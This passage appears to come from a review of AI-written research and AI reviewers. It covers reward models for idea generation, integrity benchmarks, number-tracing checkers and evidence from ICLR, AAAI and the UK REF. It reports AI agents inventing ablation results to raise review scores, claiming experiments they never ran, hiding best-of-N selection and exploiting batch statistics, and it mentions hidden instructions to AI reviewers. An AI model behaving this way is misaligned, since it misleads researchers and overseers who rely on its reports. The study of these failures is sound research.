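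The experts' ratings suggest that the training made ideas more novel, but part of that gain may come from selection. The trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and picked the one it judged most novel, which the untrained model did not do.

The same experts rated ideas from LDC, an earlier generator trained with separate reward models for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. They gave its ideas 2.62 for novelty, below the untrained model's 2.83. A model evaluator had rated LDC's ideas as more novel than the untrained model's on both sets of questions taken from conference papers, but the experts rated ideas for a different set of questions, so the results are not directly comparable. LDC did better in its own evaluation, where automatic and human overall scores had a correlation of 0.87, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

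For TIGER, the results from the two human researchers are close to an even split, so they show little. If each choice were a coin toss, the trained model would be preferred in at least 19 of 30 pairs about 10% of the time, and in at least 17 about 29% of the time. The trained model was also compared with GPT-4.1 rather than with the untrained model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

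A further experiment, with the model GPT-5.6 Terra in the researcher's place, is more informative about over-optimisation. Terra rated 2,000 ideas, a reward model learned to imitate those ratings, and the generator trained on the reward model's score. A separate evaluator subtracted points for faults such as repeating or misrepresenting earlier work. When Gu and colleagues removed these penalties, Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. Training on an imitation of Terra's ratings, without other checks, therefore produced ideas that Terra rarely chose over the full system's.

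The same reward model was no more useful for selecting ideas. Terra preferred the fully trained generator's idea to a single idea from the untrained generator in 60 of 76 comparisons. The result was the same when the reward model picked the untrained generator's idea from eight candidates.

Carrying out the ideas would give a more direct reward but is expensive. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) therefore proposes reward models that predict how well an idea would work. HARPA, a hypothesis generator described in the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), uses a reward model trained on the outcomes of earlier experiments. People rated HARPA's hypotheses as more feasible than those of another AI system, and its hypotheses led to 20 successful runs, compared with 11 for the other system.

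*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports an experiment that trained an idea generator on measured results rather than predictions. An automatic system carried out each idea for improving the training of language models, and the result became the generator's reward. The average reward rose during training, but the best result did not improve. Ideas that failed to run earned zero, so the generator could raise its average by proposing ideas that were easier to implement.

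## Grading and extracting from research that AI systems wrote

When an AI agent runs experiments and writes them up, an evaluator that reads only the paper cannot check what the agent did, so it rewards what the agent claims to have done. Human authors describe their own work too, but they often have co-authors who know how the experiments went, and they risk their reputations if they make something up. An evaluator may score an agent's paper before any person has opened the code or the logs.

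The problem gets worse when the evaluator's comments guide revision. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes a writing agent that revised its drafts in response to AI reviews. When a review asked for more ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes), the agent often made up results for studies nobody had run, and the score rose. The developers told it not to invent data, but it still tended to do so unless they also gave it detailed, well-organised summaries of the real results. Even then, at least two of the three papers they chose to present described extra experiments that never took place.

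The developers generated 18 papers, six from each of three published papers, and chose one from each group of six after reading the text and inspecting the results and code. In one group, the chosen paper scored 6 while others scored 6.25 and 6.50, but the higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims. In this single case, selecting by score would have picked a less truthful paper.

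### From run log to leaderboard

Suppose an agent's paper reports that a new method reaches 81.4% accuracy, averaged over three runs, against 79.9% for the best earlier method. The logs contain accuracies of 79.6%, 80.1% and 81.4%, which average 80.4%, but the agent put its best run in the paper's results table as the average. An extractor then reads 81.4% from the table correctly, and a leaderboard lists the method as 1.5 points better than the earlier one, when the real gain is about 0.5 points.

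The number can also go wrong at other stages.

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The code carries out the method that the paper describes | The code does something else, or uses information from the test answers |
| Log | The program saves the result with the settings that produced it | The file is missing, overwritten or badly labelled |
| Paper | The agent copies the right number into the right place | The number comes from another run or measure, or from nowhere |
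| Extractor | The model returns the number with its label and unit | The model reads the wrong row, or takes the baseline for the new method |
| Leaderboard | The table compares results from the same test | The results come from different tests, or one is the best of many runs |

Comparing the extractor's output with the paper detects only extraction errors. Comparing the paper with the logs detects copying errors and made-up results, but a number can match the log exactly and still be meaningless. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* gives an example from a task where a model must tell images of known classes from images of unfamiliar ones. The standard test code processes the two kinds in separate batches. The coding agent often wrote methods that adjusted each score using statistics from the whole batch, so the scores partly reflected which kind of batch an image was in. The apparent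 improvement in accuracy came only from this separation of the batches.

The last row of the table is a form of best-of-N selection. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, cite a case study in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The submitted numbers were real, but choosing them this way selected for luck. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation excluded the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

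### Into the Unknown

The best evidence on how often agents' papers misdescribe their work comes from a benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026). Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers, on topics including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. They also set the conditions that a successful study would have to meet. A language model turned their answers into task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits to these.

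Nine agents each attempted all 15 studies, producing 135 submissions. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and had to submit a paper along with its own code and logs. The rubric grader, GPT-6-Astra, could read all of these. It graded every submission four times, and a rubric item had to pass at least three times to count. One rubric covered integrity, including whether the reported numbers could be traced to the logs. The task descriptions given to the agents included these requirements.

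No submission met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. Many had several problems.

| Problem | Submissions (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims completed work that the agent never did | 68 |
| The agent used reserved test data during development | 23 |
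| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The agent wrote results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

A submission failed if it failed any single item. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21. But six of the nine agents would still have had no passes, so the strictness of the rule explains only a small part of the result. The newest agents did best. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4, while Claude Opus 5.5's predecessor, Claude Opus 5, passed on none.

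Lee and colleagues also read the working records behind 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments at two sizes but left four of them out of its schedule. The program it then wrote to check that everything had finished used the same incomplete schedule, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete. An agent can therefore claim work it never did without trying to deceive.

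An earlier benchmark, *MLR-Bench*, reported in May 2025 that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. Its 201 tasks came from machine-learning workshops. Agents have become much more capable since then, and the newer benchmark set different tasks and counted different faults, so the similar share of submissions that failed its integrity check (84%) doesn't show a lack of progress.

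### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions to test whether such failures are fabrication, as commentators often say. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The rest were missing from the files, though the agent may have computed some of them without saving them.

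The obvious automatic test, checking only whether a number occurs somewhere in the files, is therefore nearly useless, because it would accept between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match is a configuration setting unrelated to the result.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker without a language model. For each number in a paper, it finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value. It scores each entry by how many words its label and file path share with the sentence or table cell around the number. It repeats this for up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers put in the same place. The checker certifies the original number only if its match scores high enough and no decoy scores as high. For example, one paper reported a "half-chain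 entropy" of 0.8749. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and no decoy matched as well, so the checker certified the number.

Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified (92%) were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the others were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so treating an uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. Given the same evidence, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised more of the traceable numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

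If developers start to train agents against the checker, an agent could learn to get a certificate by saving an invented number under the right label, because it writes the result files as well as the paper. Nothing suggests that the agents in this benchmark did this, and they had no reason to. Rerunning the code would expose many such numbers.

### Running the code again

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the results in 188 research reports from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods. They set aside 92 of the reports, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They reproduced the reported numbers for 33 of the remaining 96. Many of the other 63 failed for practical reasons. In one case, the code produced an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24 because a file contained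 a web page rather than a trained model.

A paper can also be wrong even if its number is reproduced. In 8 of the 33 successful cases, and 28 of all 96, the code had at least one fault, such as using a different method from the one in the report. One report credited an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but the code used another technique. An extractor could record the right score for such a paper and attach it to the wrong method.

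Shen and colleagues did the manual checks to test their auditing system, ReAgent, which compares the report with the code and then runs the code. Their published rates imply that ReAgent identified 23 of the 28 faulty cases and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. The general coding agent Codex, using the same model, identified 19 but wrongly flagged 47. A third tool, adapted from a related task, flagged 94 of the 96 cases. Giving an evaluator the code therefore doesn't guarantee a useful audit, and false alarms are as much of a problem here as they were for reviewers looking for fabricated papers.

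Audits would be easier if agents kept better records. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that current logs record an agent's actions and references but do not link each claim to its evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that tools for recording where results come from already exist, but that agents seldom use them in a way that lets outsiders check the work. Instructions alone may not fix this. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, although the task descriptions listed what the agents had to supply.

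### Accurate extraction of false claims

Language models can be very accurate at extracting what a paper claims. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model o3-mini read 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and extracted each paper's question, factual background and hypotheses. Of the authors surveyed, 99.7% confirmed the extracted question and background, and 98.6% confirmed the hypotheses.

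Authors know what they meant, so this is strong evidence that the extraction was faithful to the text. It is not evidence that the hypotheses were true, because an extractor could be just as faithful to a paper full of invented results. Extracting numbers also leaves less room for error than extracting hypotheses, which can be paraphrased loosely and still be right. An extractor that read each number correctly 98.6% of the time, with independent errors, would make at least one mistake, such as taking a number from the wrong row, in about half of all papers with 50 numbers.

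An AI-written paper has no human author who knows what happened in the experiments, so checking it depends on the code and logs. A useful test would compare the extractor's output with the paper, then the paper with the code and logs. In the leaderboard example, 81.4% matches the paper but not the code and logs. With a separate error rate for each step, a developer could tell whether to replace the extractor or distrust the papers. The tests by Alfaqeeh and colleagues cover the second step, but they start from numbers that a program had located in the papers' source files, so they don't measure errors by a language-model extractor.

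The Jr. AI Scientist project greatly reduced errors in copied numbers by using a program to convert saved ablation results directly into tables for the paper. The agent still wrote the text around the tables, and the developers found that it often exaggerated the results.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

Developers also use AI reviewers to argue that their systems are getting better at research. The best-known case is *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, in which the AI Scientist's developers first tested their Automated Reviewer on human-written papers and then applied it to papers their system wrote. The reviewer writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision.

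The developers first compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers had also scored 66% in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, so the developers concluded that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people.

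The Automated Reviewer and human reviewers have the same average error rate, but their rates for the two kinds of error are almost exactly reversed. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. For human reviewers, the figures were 17% and 52%. The difference matters for AI-generated papers because most of them are weak. Suppose 5 papers in a batch of 100 deserve acceptance. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 4 of the good papers and 49 of the bad ones, while human reviewers would accept about 2 and 16.

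In the second step, the reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer language models and to papers whose experiments used more computing power. The developers concluded that paper quality improves with both. This conclusion would hold even if the reviewer overrated every paper by the same amount, but it depends on the reviewer's errors not growing as the models improve or as the system runs more experiments.

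There are two reasons to doubt this. Newer models may do better research, but they may also write more persuasively, as the stronger effect of GPT-5.4's edits in Baumann's rewriting experiment suggests. More computing power produces more evidence, but it also gives the system more results to choose from. The AI Scientist carries its best-performing version from one stage of the experiments to the next, so a longer search is more likely to end with a lucky result. The test on conference papers could not measure either effect, because people wrote those papers.

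Newer models probably do produce better research. In *Into the Unknown*, where the grader could read the code and logs, the newest agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also did better than their predecessors. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Experts could measure it by rating papers from older and newer models, with access to the files but with the model names hidden.

The developers submitted three papers to human reviewers at an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. This is evidence that the system can produce a paper that passes human review, but people had chosen the three papers from a larger set after checking, among other things, that the code implemented the idea. Three papers are also too few to test a trend. The team's researchers judged that one of the three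 met the workshop's standard and that none was good enough for the main conference.

### Preference for machine-written papers

Self-preference could distort any comparison between human and AI-written research. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions, and a DeepSeek model then reviewed all 200. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs and the human paper in 26%, with the rest tied. For 15 of the pairs with the largest differences in score, human annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%.

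With so few pairs, the human result could easily be due to chance. The pairs were also extreme cases, where the model's scores were most likely to be wrong. Still, the annotators showed no sign of the model's strong preference for AI-written papers.

The 66% doesn't measure self-preference alone, because the AI-written papers contained no real results. To save time, the system predicted what each experiment would find and wrote up the predictions. The reviewer may have liked the writing, or it may have been impressed by results that were tidier than real ones. Another test by Li, Gu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the writing. When a language model polished 40% of the text in human papers, their average score rose by 0.25 points, from 5.69 to 5.94, which is nearly as large as the average gap of 0.28 between the AI-written and human papers. But the polished papers had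 started with below-average scores, so some of the rise may be due to chance.

Reviewers based on models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba also preferred the AI-written papers. The bias therefore seems to favour AI-written papers in general, and using a different company's model as the reviewer may not remove it.

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger reversal for literature reviews. In the study, 105 researchers compared pairs of drafts on topics they knew, without being told who or what had written them. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings, a system used in chess in which a higher number means more wins against stronger opponents. Human drafts ranked first of ten sources for overall usefulness, with a rating of 1669, and GPT-5.2 ranked second with 1449. When the language model Qwen3-235B judged a sample of 500 comparisons, GPT-5.2 ranked first with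 2490 and human drafts ranked eighth with 310.

Yet Qwen3 ranked the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.97 calculated from the published ratings. It showed little favour to its own drafts, which it ranked fifth and the experts ranked sixth. This gives some support for using a model to compare AI systems with one another, as the AI Scientist's developers did, though these drafts were literature reviews, which contain no new experiments for an agent to misreport. Qwen3's main error was to underrate the human drafts, which is a strong reason not to use an untested model to decide whether AI systems write better reviews than people.

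Self-preference could also have affected *Into the Unknown*, because GPT-6-Astra was both the grader and one of the agents. OpenAI's two agents earned 17 of the 21 integrity passes. To test the grader's influence, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubrics. OpenAI's agents still ranked ahead of Anthropic's, and the open-weight models still came last, so a preference for its own company's models is unlikely to explain GPT-6-Astra's ranking. But Claude passed twice as many submissions as GPT-6-Astra, so the number of failures depends heavily on the grader. If passes doubled across the whole benchmark, 42 submissions would pass and more than two thirds would still fail.

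## What records of real reviewing and research assessment show

Conferences and public bodies keep records of how people have judged research, which researchers can compare with reviews and scores from language models. The records cover tens of thousands of papers, written and reviewed by people with careers at stake. Unlike laboratory experiments, they can also show how often something happens in practice.

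Records of real reviewing and assessment usually contain only one version of each paper. If a model gives higher scores to abstracts with long words, the words may have raised the scores, or researchers who do better work may use more technical terms. Unlike in a rewriting experiment, analysts using these records can only compare different papers and adjust for the other differences that have been measured.

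### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In November 2025, Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. The detector labelled no human review from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

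Baumann and colleagues used these labels to analyse all 75,800 reviews. To check the labels, they searched comments by the papers' authors for complaints that a particular review was AI-generated. They found 58 complaints, and Pangram had labelled 50 of the reviews concerned fully AI-generated. This supports the labels, but only for reviews suspicious enough to provoke a complaint.

The team then measured how similar reviews of different papers were, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and wording). The average similarity was 0.486 among AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among other reviews, a Cohen's d of 0.29. If similarity is normally distributed in both groups, a random pair of AI-generated reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. AI-generated reviews were also longer, and the effect fell to 0.14 among reviews of similar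 length. The effect was 0.35 when the team compared only the weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries don't explain it.

The difference in similarity at ICLR was 4%, much smaller than in the team's own simulation, where GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were 37% more similar than human reviews. Real reviewers probably use a variety of models and prompts, and many of the "other" reviews were partly AI-written, which would also narrow the gap. Similarity matters for gaming because an edit that gets a better review from one AI reviewer may also get one from the next. But embeddings measure how similar the texts are, and two reviews with similar wording can still disagree about a paper.

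AI assistance may also change what reviewers write about. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 mentioned originality noticeably less often than other reviews. Reviews at NeurIPS showed no significant change, perhaps because most of the available reviews were of accepted papers.

### Predicting the conference's decisions

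Baumann and colleagues also tested how well human and AI scores predicted whether ICLR accepted a paper. They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The AUC needs no acceptance threshold, so being equally generous to every paper doesn't lower an AI reviewer's result.

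| Papers included | Number of papers | Human scores | AI scores | All scores together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human and one AI review | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two of each | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Human scores predicted the decisions better, but they had also helped to determine them, as in Zhang's comparison. If the area chairs, who recommend the decisions, had accepted the papers with the highest average human score, the human AUC would have been 1 even if the reviewers had judged the papers poorly.

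The area chairs also had a reason to discount the AI-generated reviews. ICLR reports in its retrospective on the 2026 conference that it ran two detectors on all reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The chairs were to consider this when looking for low-quality reviews. If a chair ignored a flagged review, the AI scores would predict the decision less well, even if the review was right.

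Averaging also helped the human scores. Papers had about four reviews each, most of them human, so the human score was usually an average of several ratings, while the AI score often came from only one. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank from 0.112 to 0.047.

After someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers, ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied and assigned new area chairs. This removed one smaller source of circularity, because the scores could not drift towards the eventual decision during discussion, as they might in other years.

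All the scores together predicted decisions better than human scores alone. The AI reviews may have reflected merits and faults that the human reviewers missed, or the area chairs may have taken every rating into account. The AUC can't show which explanation is right, because it measures agreement with the decision rather than with the quality of the research.

### Leniency that looks like self-preference

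Emi found that AI-generated reviews gave higher ratings and that papers with more AI-generated text received lower ratings. Together, these patterns can make AI-assisted reviewers seem to favour AI-assisted papers.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using word frequencies to detect AI assistance. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did. For AI-assisted papers, the difference was 0.63 points. The extra 0.38 points persisted after an adjustment for subject area.

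Sharma and colleagues found that differences in paper quality explained why AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers. These reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.1 points to every strong paper and 0.9 to every weak one, whether or not it was written with AI help. If one in five human-written papers is weak, those papers gain 0.26 points on average. If two in three AI-assisted papers are weak, they gain 0.63, so the reviewers appear to prefer AI-assisted writing even though it doesn't affect their scores.

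This result doesn't rule out self-preference in automatic reviewers such as those in the *LLM-REVal* experiment, because many of the AI-assisted reviews involved a person. When Sharma and colleagues had models write whole reviews, the ratings fell in too narrow a range to separate good papers from bad. People who reviewed with AI assistance were much less lenient than the models on their own.

### Style and scores in UK research assessment

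Nearly all of this evidence comes from machine learning, but the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) covers every academic field. Its results affect how much public funding universities receive. Expert panels grade each piece of research from 1* to 4* ("world-leading").

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, used the scores that three ChatGPT models gave to 99,277 journal articles submitted to REF 2021. The models saw only titles and abstracts. One measure of style was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the US school grade needed to understand a text.

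Abstracts that were harder to read had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 fields and lower scores in one. They had higher REF scores in nine fields and lower ones in six. In engineering, for example, the rank correlation between reading grade level and score was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the REF.

Abstract length was less consistently related to ChatGPT's scores, so an author could not rely on writing more to get a higher score. Longer abstracts scored higher in 22 fields, including history, but lower in seven, including clinical medicine. Longer abstracts were associated with higher REF scores in three fields and lower ones in 12.

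The REF destroyed its scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. This is a serious weakness because averaging weakens any correlation between style and scores. If an article's own score had a correlation of 0.3 with its department's average, a correlation of 0.35 between style and the panel's scores would fall to about 0.1. In clinical medicine, the correlation with grade level was 0.353 for ChatGPT and 0.069 for the departmental averages, so averaging could explain much of the gap.

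As a check, they analysed 500 articles with individual scores in each of six health and life science fields. ChatGPT's scores were again more closely related to reading difficulty than the individual scores were. In clinical medicine, the correlations were 0.329 for ChatGPT and 0.124 for the individual scores. The individual scores were Thelwall's own estimates of what the REF would have awarded. Thelwall works in a school of information and journalism, so the check compares ChatGPT with one person judging work in six fields outside their own, not with the expert panels.

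Fields where reading difficulty correlates with REF scores and ChatGPT scores in opposite directions provide better evidence, because dilution weakens a correlation but doesn't reverse it. In at least five fields, harder-to-read abstracts had significantly lower REF scores but not significantly lower ChatGPT scores. Citations provide another comparison, since each article has its own count. In several biomedical and physical sciences, ChatGPT's scores rose with reading difficulty, while citation rates had a weaker and usually negative relation with it. ChatGPT therefore probably favours complex abstracts more than other measures of quality do, but by an uncertain amount.

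ChatGPT may also be responding to something associated with complex language, such as the research method. Kousha and Thelwall mention an earlier study of tourism research in which ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to work with complex statistics and lower scores to surveys. Statistical abstracts probably contain longer words, so higher scores for certain methods could look like higher scores for a certain style.

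### Claims of novelty

*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) is a second analysis of the REF articles, focused on claims of novelty in their abstracts. A language model picked out 810 of 30,303 common three-word phrases that might signal such a claim. The two researchers, judging independently, both accepted 282 of these, such as "report the first" and "a novel mechanism". About 17% of the abstracts contained at least one of the 282.

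Abstracts with a novelty phrase scored between 0.080 and 0.106 points higher on the four-point scale, depending on the broad subject area. One of the models also scored originality, significance and rigour separately. In health and life sciences, these abstracts scored 0.116 points higher for originality, but only 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 for rigour. In 30 of the 34 fields, the difference was largest for originality.

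This pattern is narrower than in the abstract-rewriting experiment by Li and colleagues, where ratings for soundness also rose. We would expect it from an evaluator that accepts the claim and applies the REF's criteria, which reward originality. The claim may be true, since researchers who say they are the first to report something often are, but the evaluator can't check it from an abstract alone.

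The phrases were also associated with a higher position in ChatGPT's ranking than in the ranking by departmental average in 33 of the 34 fields, significantly so in 26. This is weak evidence of a difference from expert judgement, because the departmental average hides the grades the REF panel gave to individual articles. If a department with average grades submits one highly original article, and both ChatGPT and the panel give it 4*, the article still ranks higher with ChatGPT. Kousha and Thelwall say that the result does not show that ChatGPT is more sensitive to such wording than individual REF reviewers.

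Experiments suggest that at least part of the link is causal. Kousha and Thelwall cite one in which language models rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 submissions to make their novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Five AI reviewers generally gave the assertive versions higher scores and the cautious versions lower scores, although the effects varied between models.

ChatGPT did not exist when the REF 2021 articles were submitted, so the correlations in both REF studies can't be the result of authors gaming the model. They do point to features that someone might exploit in future.

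### Writing complexity as a signal

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether complex writing is still associated with better research now that language models can produce such writing.

They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which cover most of the sciences and social sciences. They identified AI-assisted papers by comparing the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in versions that GPT-3.5 rewrote. They again measured complexity by combining sentence length and syllables per word. For preprints posted since 2023, they took publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a sign of quality.

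More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without detected AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. This reversal occurred in all three collections and remained after adjustment for field and month. Promotional language followed the same pattern. AI-assisted papers also had more complex writing on average, so a style once associated with better work became more common in the papers where it was associated with worse outcomes.

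Publication is a rough measure of quality, and a preprint from early 2024 had only a few months to get published. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 and found the same reversal.

They do not claim that AI assistance caused the reversal. Their detector misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, so the AI-assisted group consists mostly of people who left much of it unchanged. Within that group, the more complex abstracts may be those the model wrote more of. Authors who delegate the most writing may also take less care over the research. Either explanation would account for the reversal even if AI assistance had no effect on the quality of anyone's work.

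Complex writing has become a less reliable sign of quality, whatever the cause. An evaluator that learned from older papers to link the two would now overrate some of the AI-assisted papers that human reviewers liked least. This is a prediction, because Kusumegi and colleagues did not score the preprints with a language model, and the REF articles date from before such models were in common use. The preprint data also end in June 2024, and later models write differently.

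### The AAAI-26 pilot

Reviewers at ICLR decided for themselves whether to use AI, whereas the AAAI-26 conference made it an official part of the process. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that all 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system produced the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. It gave no ratings or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. AAAI promised in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) that people would make all the decisions.

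The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee the reviewers, and received 5,834 responses. In each response, the respondent assessed one human or AI review by rating their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria.

| Statement about the review | Average for AI reviews compared with human reviews |
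|---|---|
| It identified technical errors | 0.67 higher |
| It raised points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 higher |
| It suggested improvements to the presentation | 0.54 higher |
| It suggested improvements to the research design | 0.49 higher |
| It was thorough | 0.48 higher |
| It overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 higher |
| It contained technical errors | 0.22 higher |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 higher |

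Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. The most common criticism in written comments was that the reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and significance. Respondents also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misread content and a shallow understanding of the field. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had overlooked something a human would probably have caught.

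The survey was voluntary, and different people answered about the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge reviews more harshly than committee members do, this alone would make the human reviews look worse. Authors also preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because an AI review had no rating and so could not recommend rejecting their paper.

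The lack of a rating also limits gaming, since authors have no score to raise. They could still seek a more favourable written review, which might influence the people making the decision. About 14% of reviewers and senior committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 56% said it had not. Because every paper in full review received an AI review, the organisers could not compare decisions made with and without one.

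Leaving out ratings may also have avoided inflated scores. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had actually accepted fewer than 25% of submissions. Verma also notes that the AAAI pilot provides no information about reviewers who use AI privately.

NeurIPS designed a more informative experiment for 2026. As Baumann and colleagues describe it, the conference randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with free use of a language model, or with a more structured form of assistance. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. According to NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, the organisers also log all of the reviewers' prompts and the model's responses. Reviewers and authors must consent, so participants may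 not be typical.

### Evidence that authors are gaming AI reviewers

Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that authors would write for the AI's preferences instead of for scientific quality. The rewriting experiments show that this can work, but not how many authors do it. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) survey 230 publications and institutional records, and warn against treating evidence that something can be done as evidence of how common it is. They add that a higher score for the same scientific content does not show that a conference's decisions are affected.

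The clearest evidence of deliberate gaming is the hidden instructions to AI reviewers that people have found in public manuscripts. Evidence about ordinary rewriting is much more ambiguous. Pangram's detector classified more than half of the text as AI-generated in 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions, but authors use language models for many reasons, including to write in a second language. These papers were not necessarily written to please an AI reviewer. They also received lower ratings on average, so if authors were using AI mainly to raise their scores, it wasn't very effective.

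Authors have a motive to tailor papers to AI reviewers, since 8,108 of the 14,174 papers (57%) in Baumann's analysis of ICLR decisions had at least one AI-generated review. But the gain is likely to be small as long as people write most of the reviews. Baumann's single rewrite raised AI ratings by 0.45 points. If it had the same effect on the 21% of ICLR reviews that were AI-generated and no effect on the human ones, it would add 0.45 × 0.21, or about 0.09 points, to the average paper's mean rating. The repeated edits in Yang's experiment, which gained 1.21 points, would add about 0.25. Either gain could matter for a borderline paper, and both would grow with the share of AI-generated reviews.

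Better evidence would come from successive versions of the same papers. A service that reviews drafts could count how often authors resubmit a paper with new wording but identical results, and whether they stop once the score is high enough. Researchers could also take preprints posted before a conference announced AI reviewing and compare them with the versions authors later submitted. Gaming would still be hard to distinguish from honest revision, because authors have always reworded their papers in response to criticism. Baumann and colleagues point out that laundering a paper breaks no current conference policy, so authors can openly say that they used AI to improve the writing.

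## How closely model scores match expert judgement, and how closely experts match each other

Researchers who test an AI reviewer against a conference's decisions usually treat those decisions as correct. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested how much its decisions depend on who does the reviewing by having two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026).

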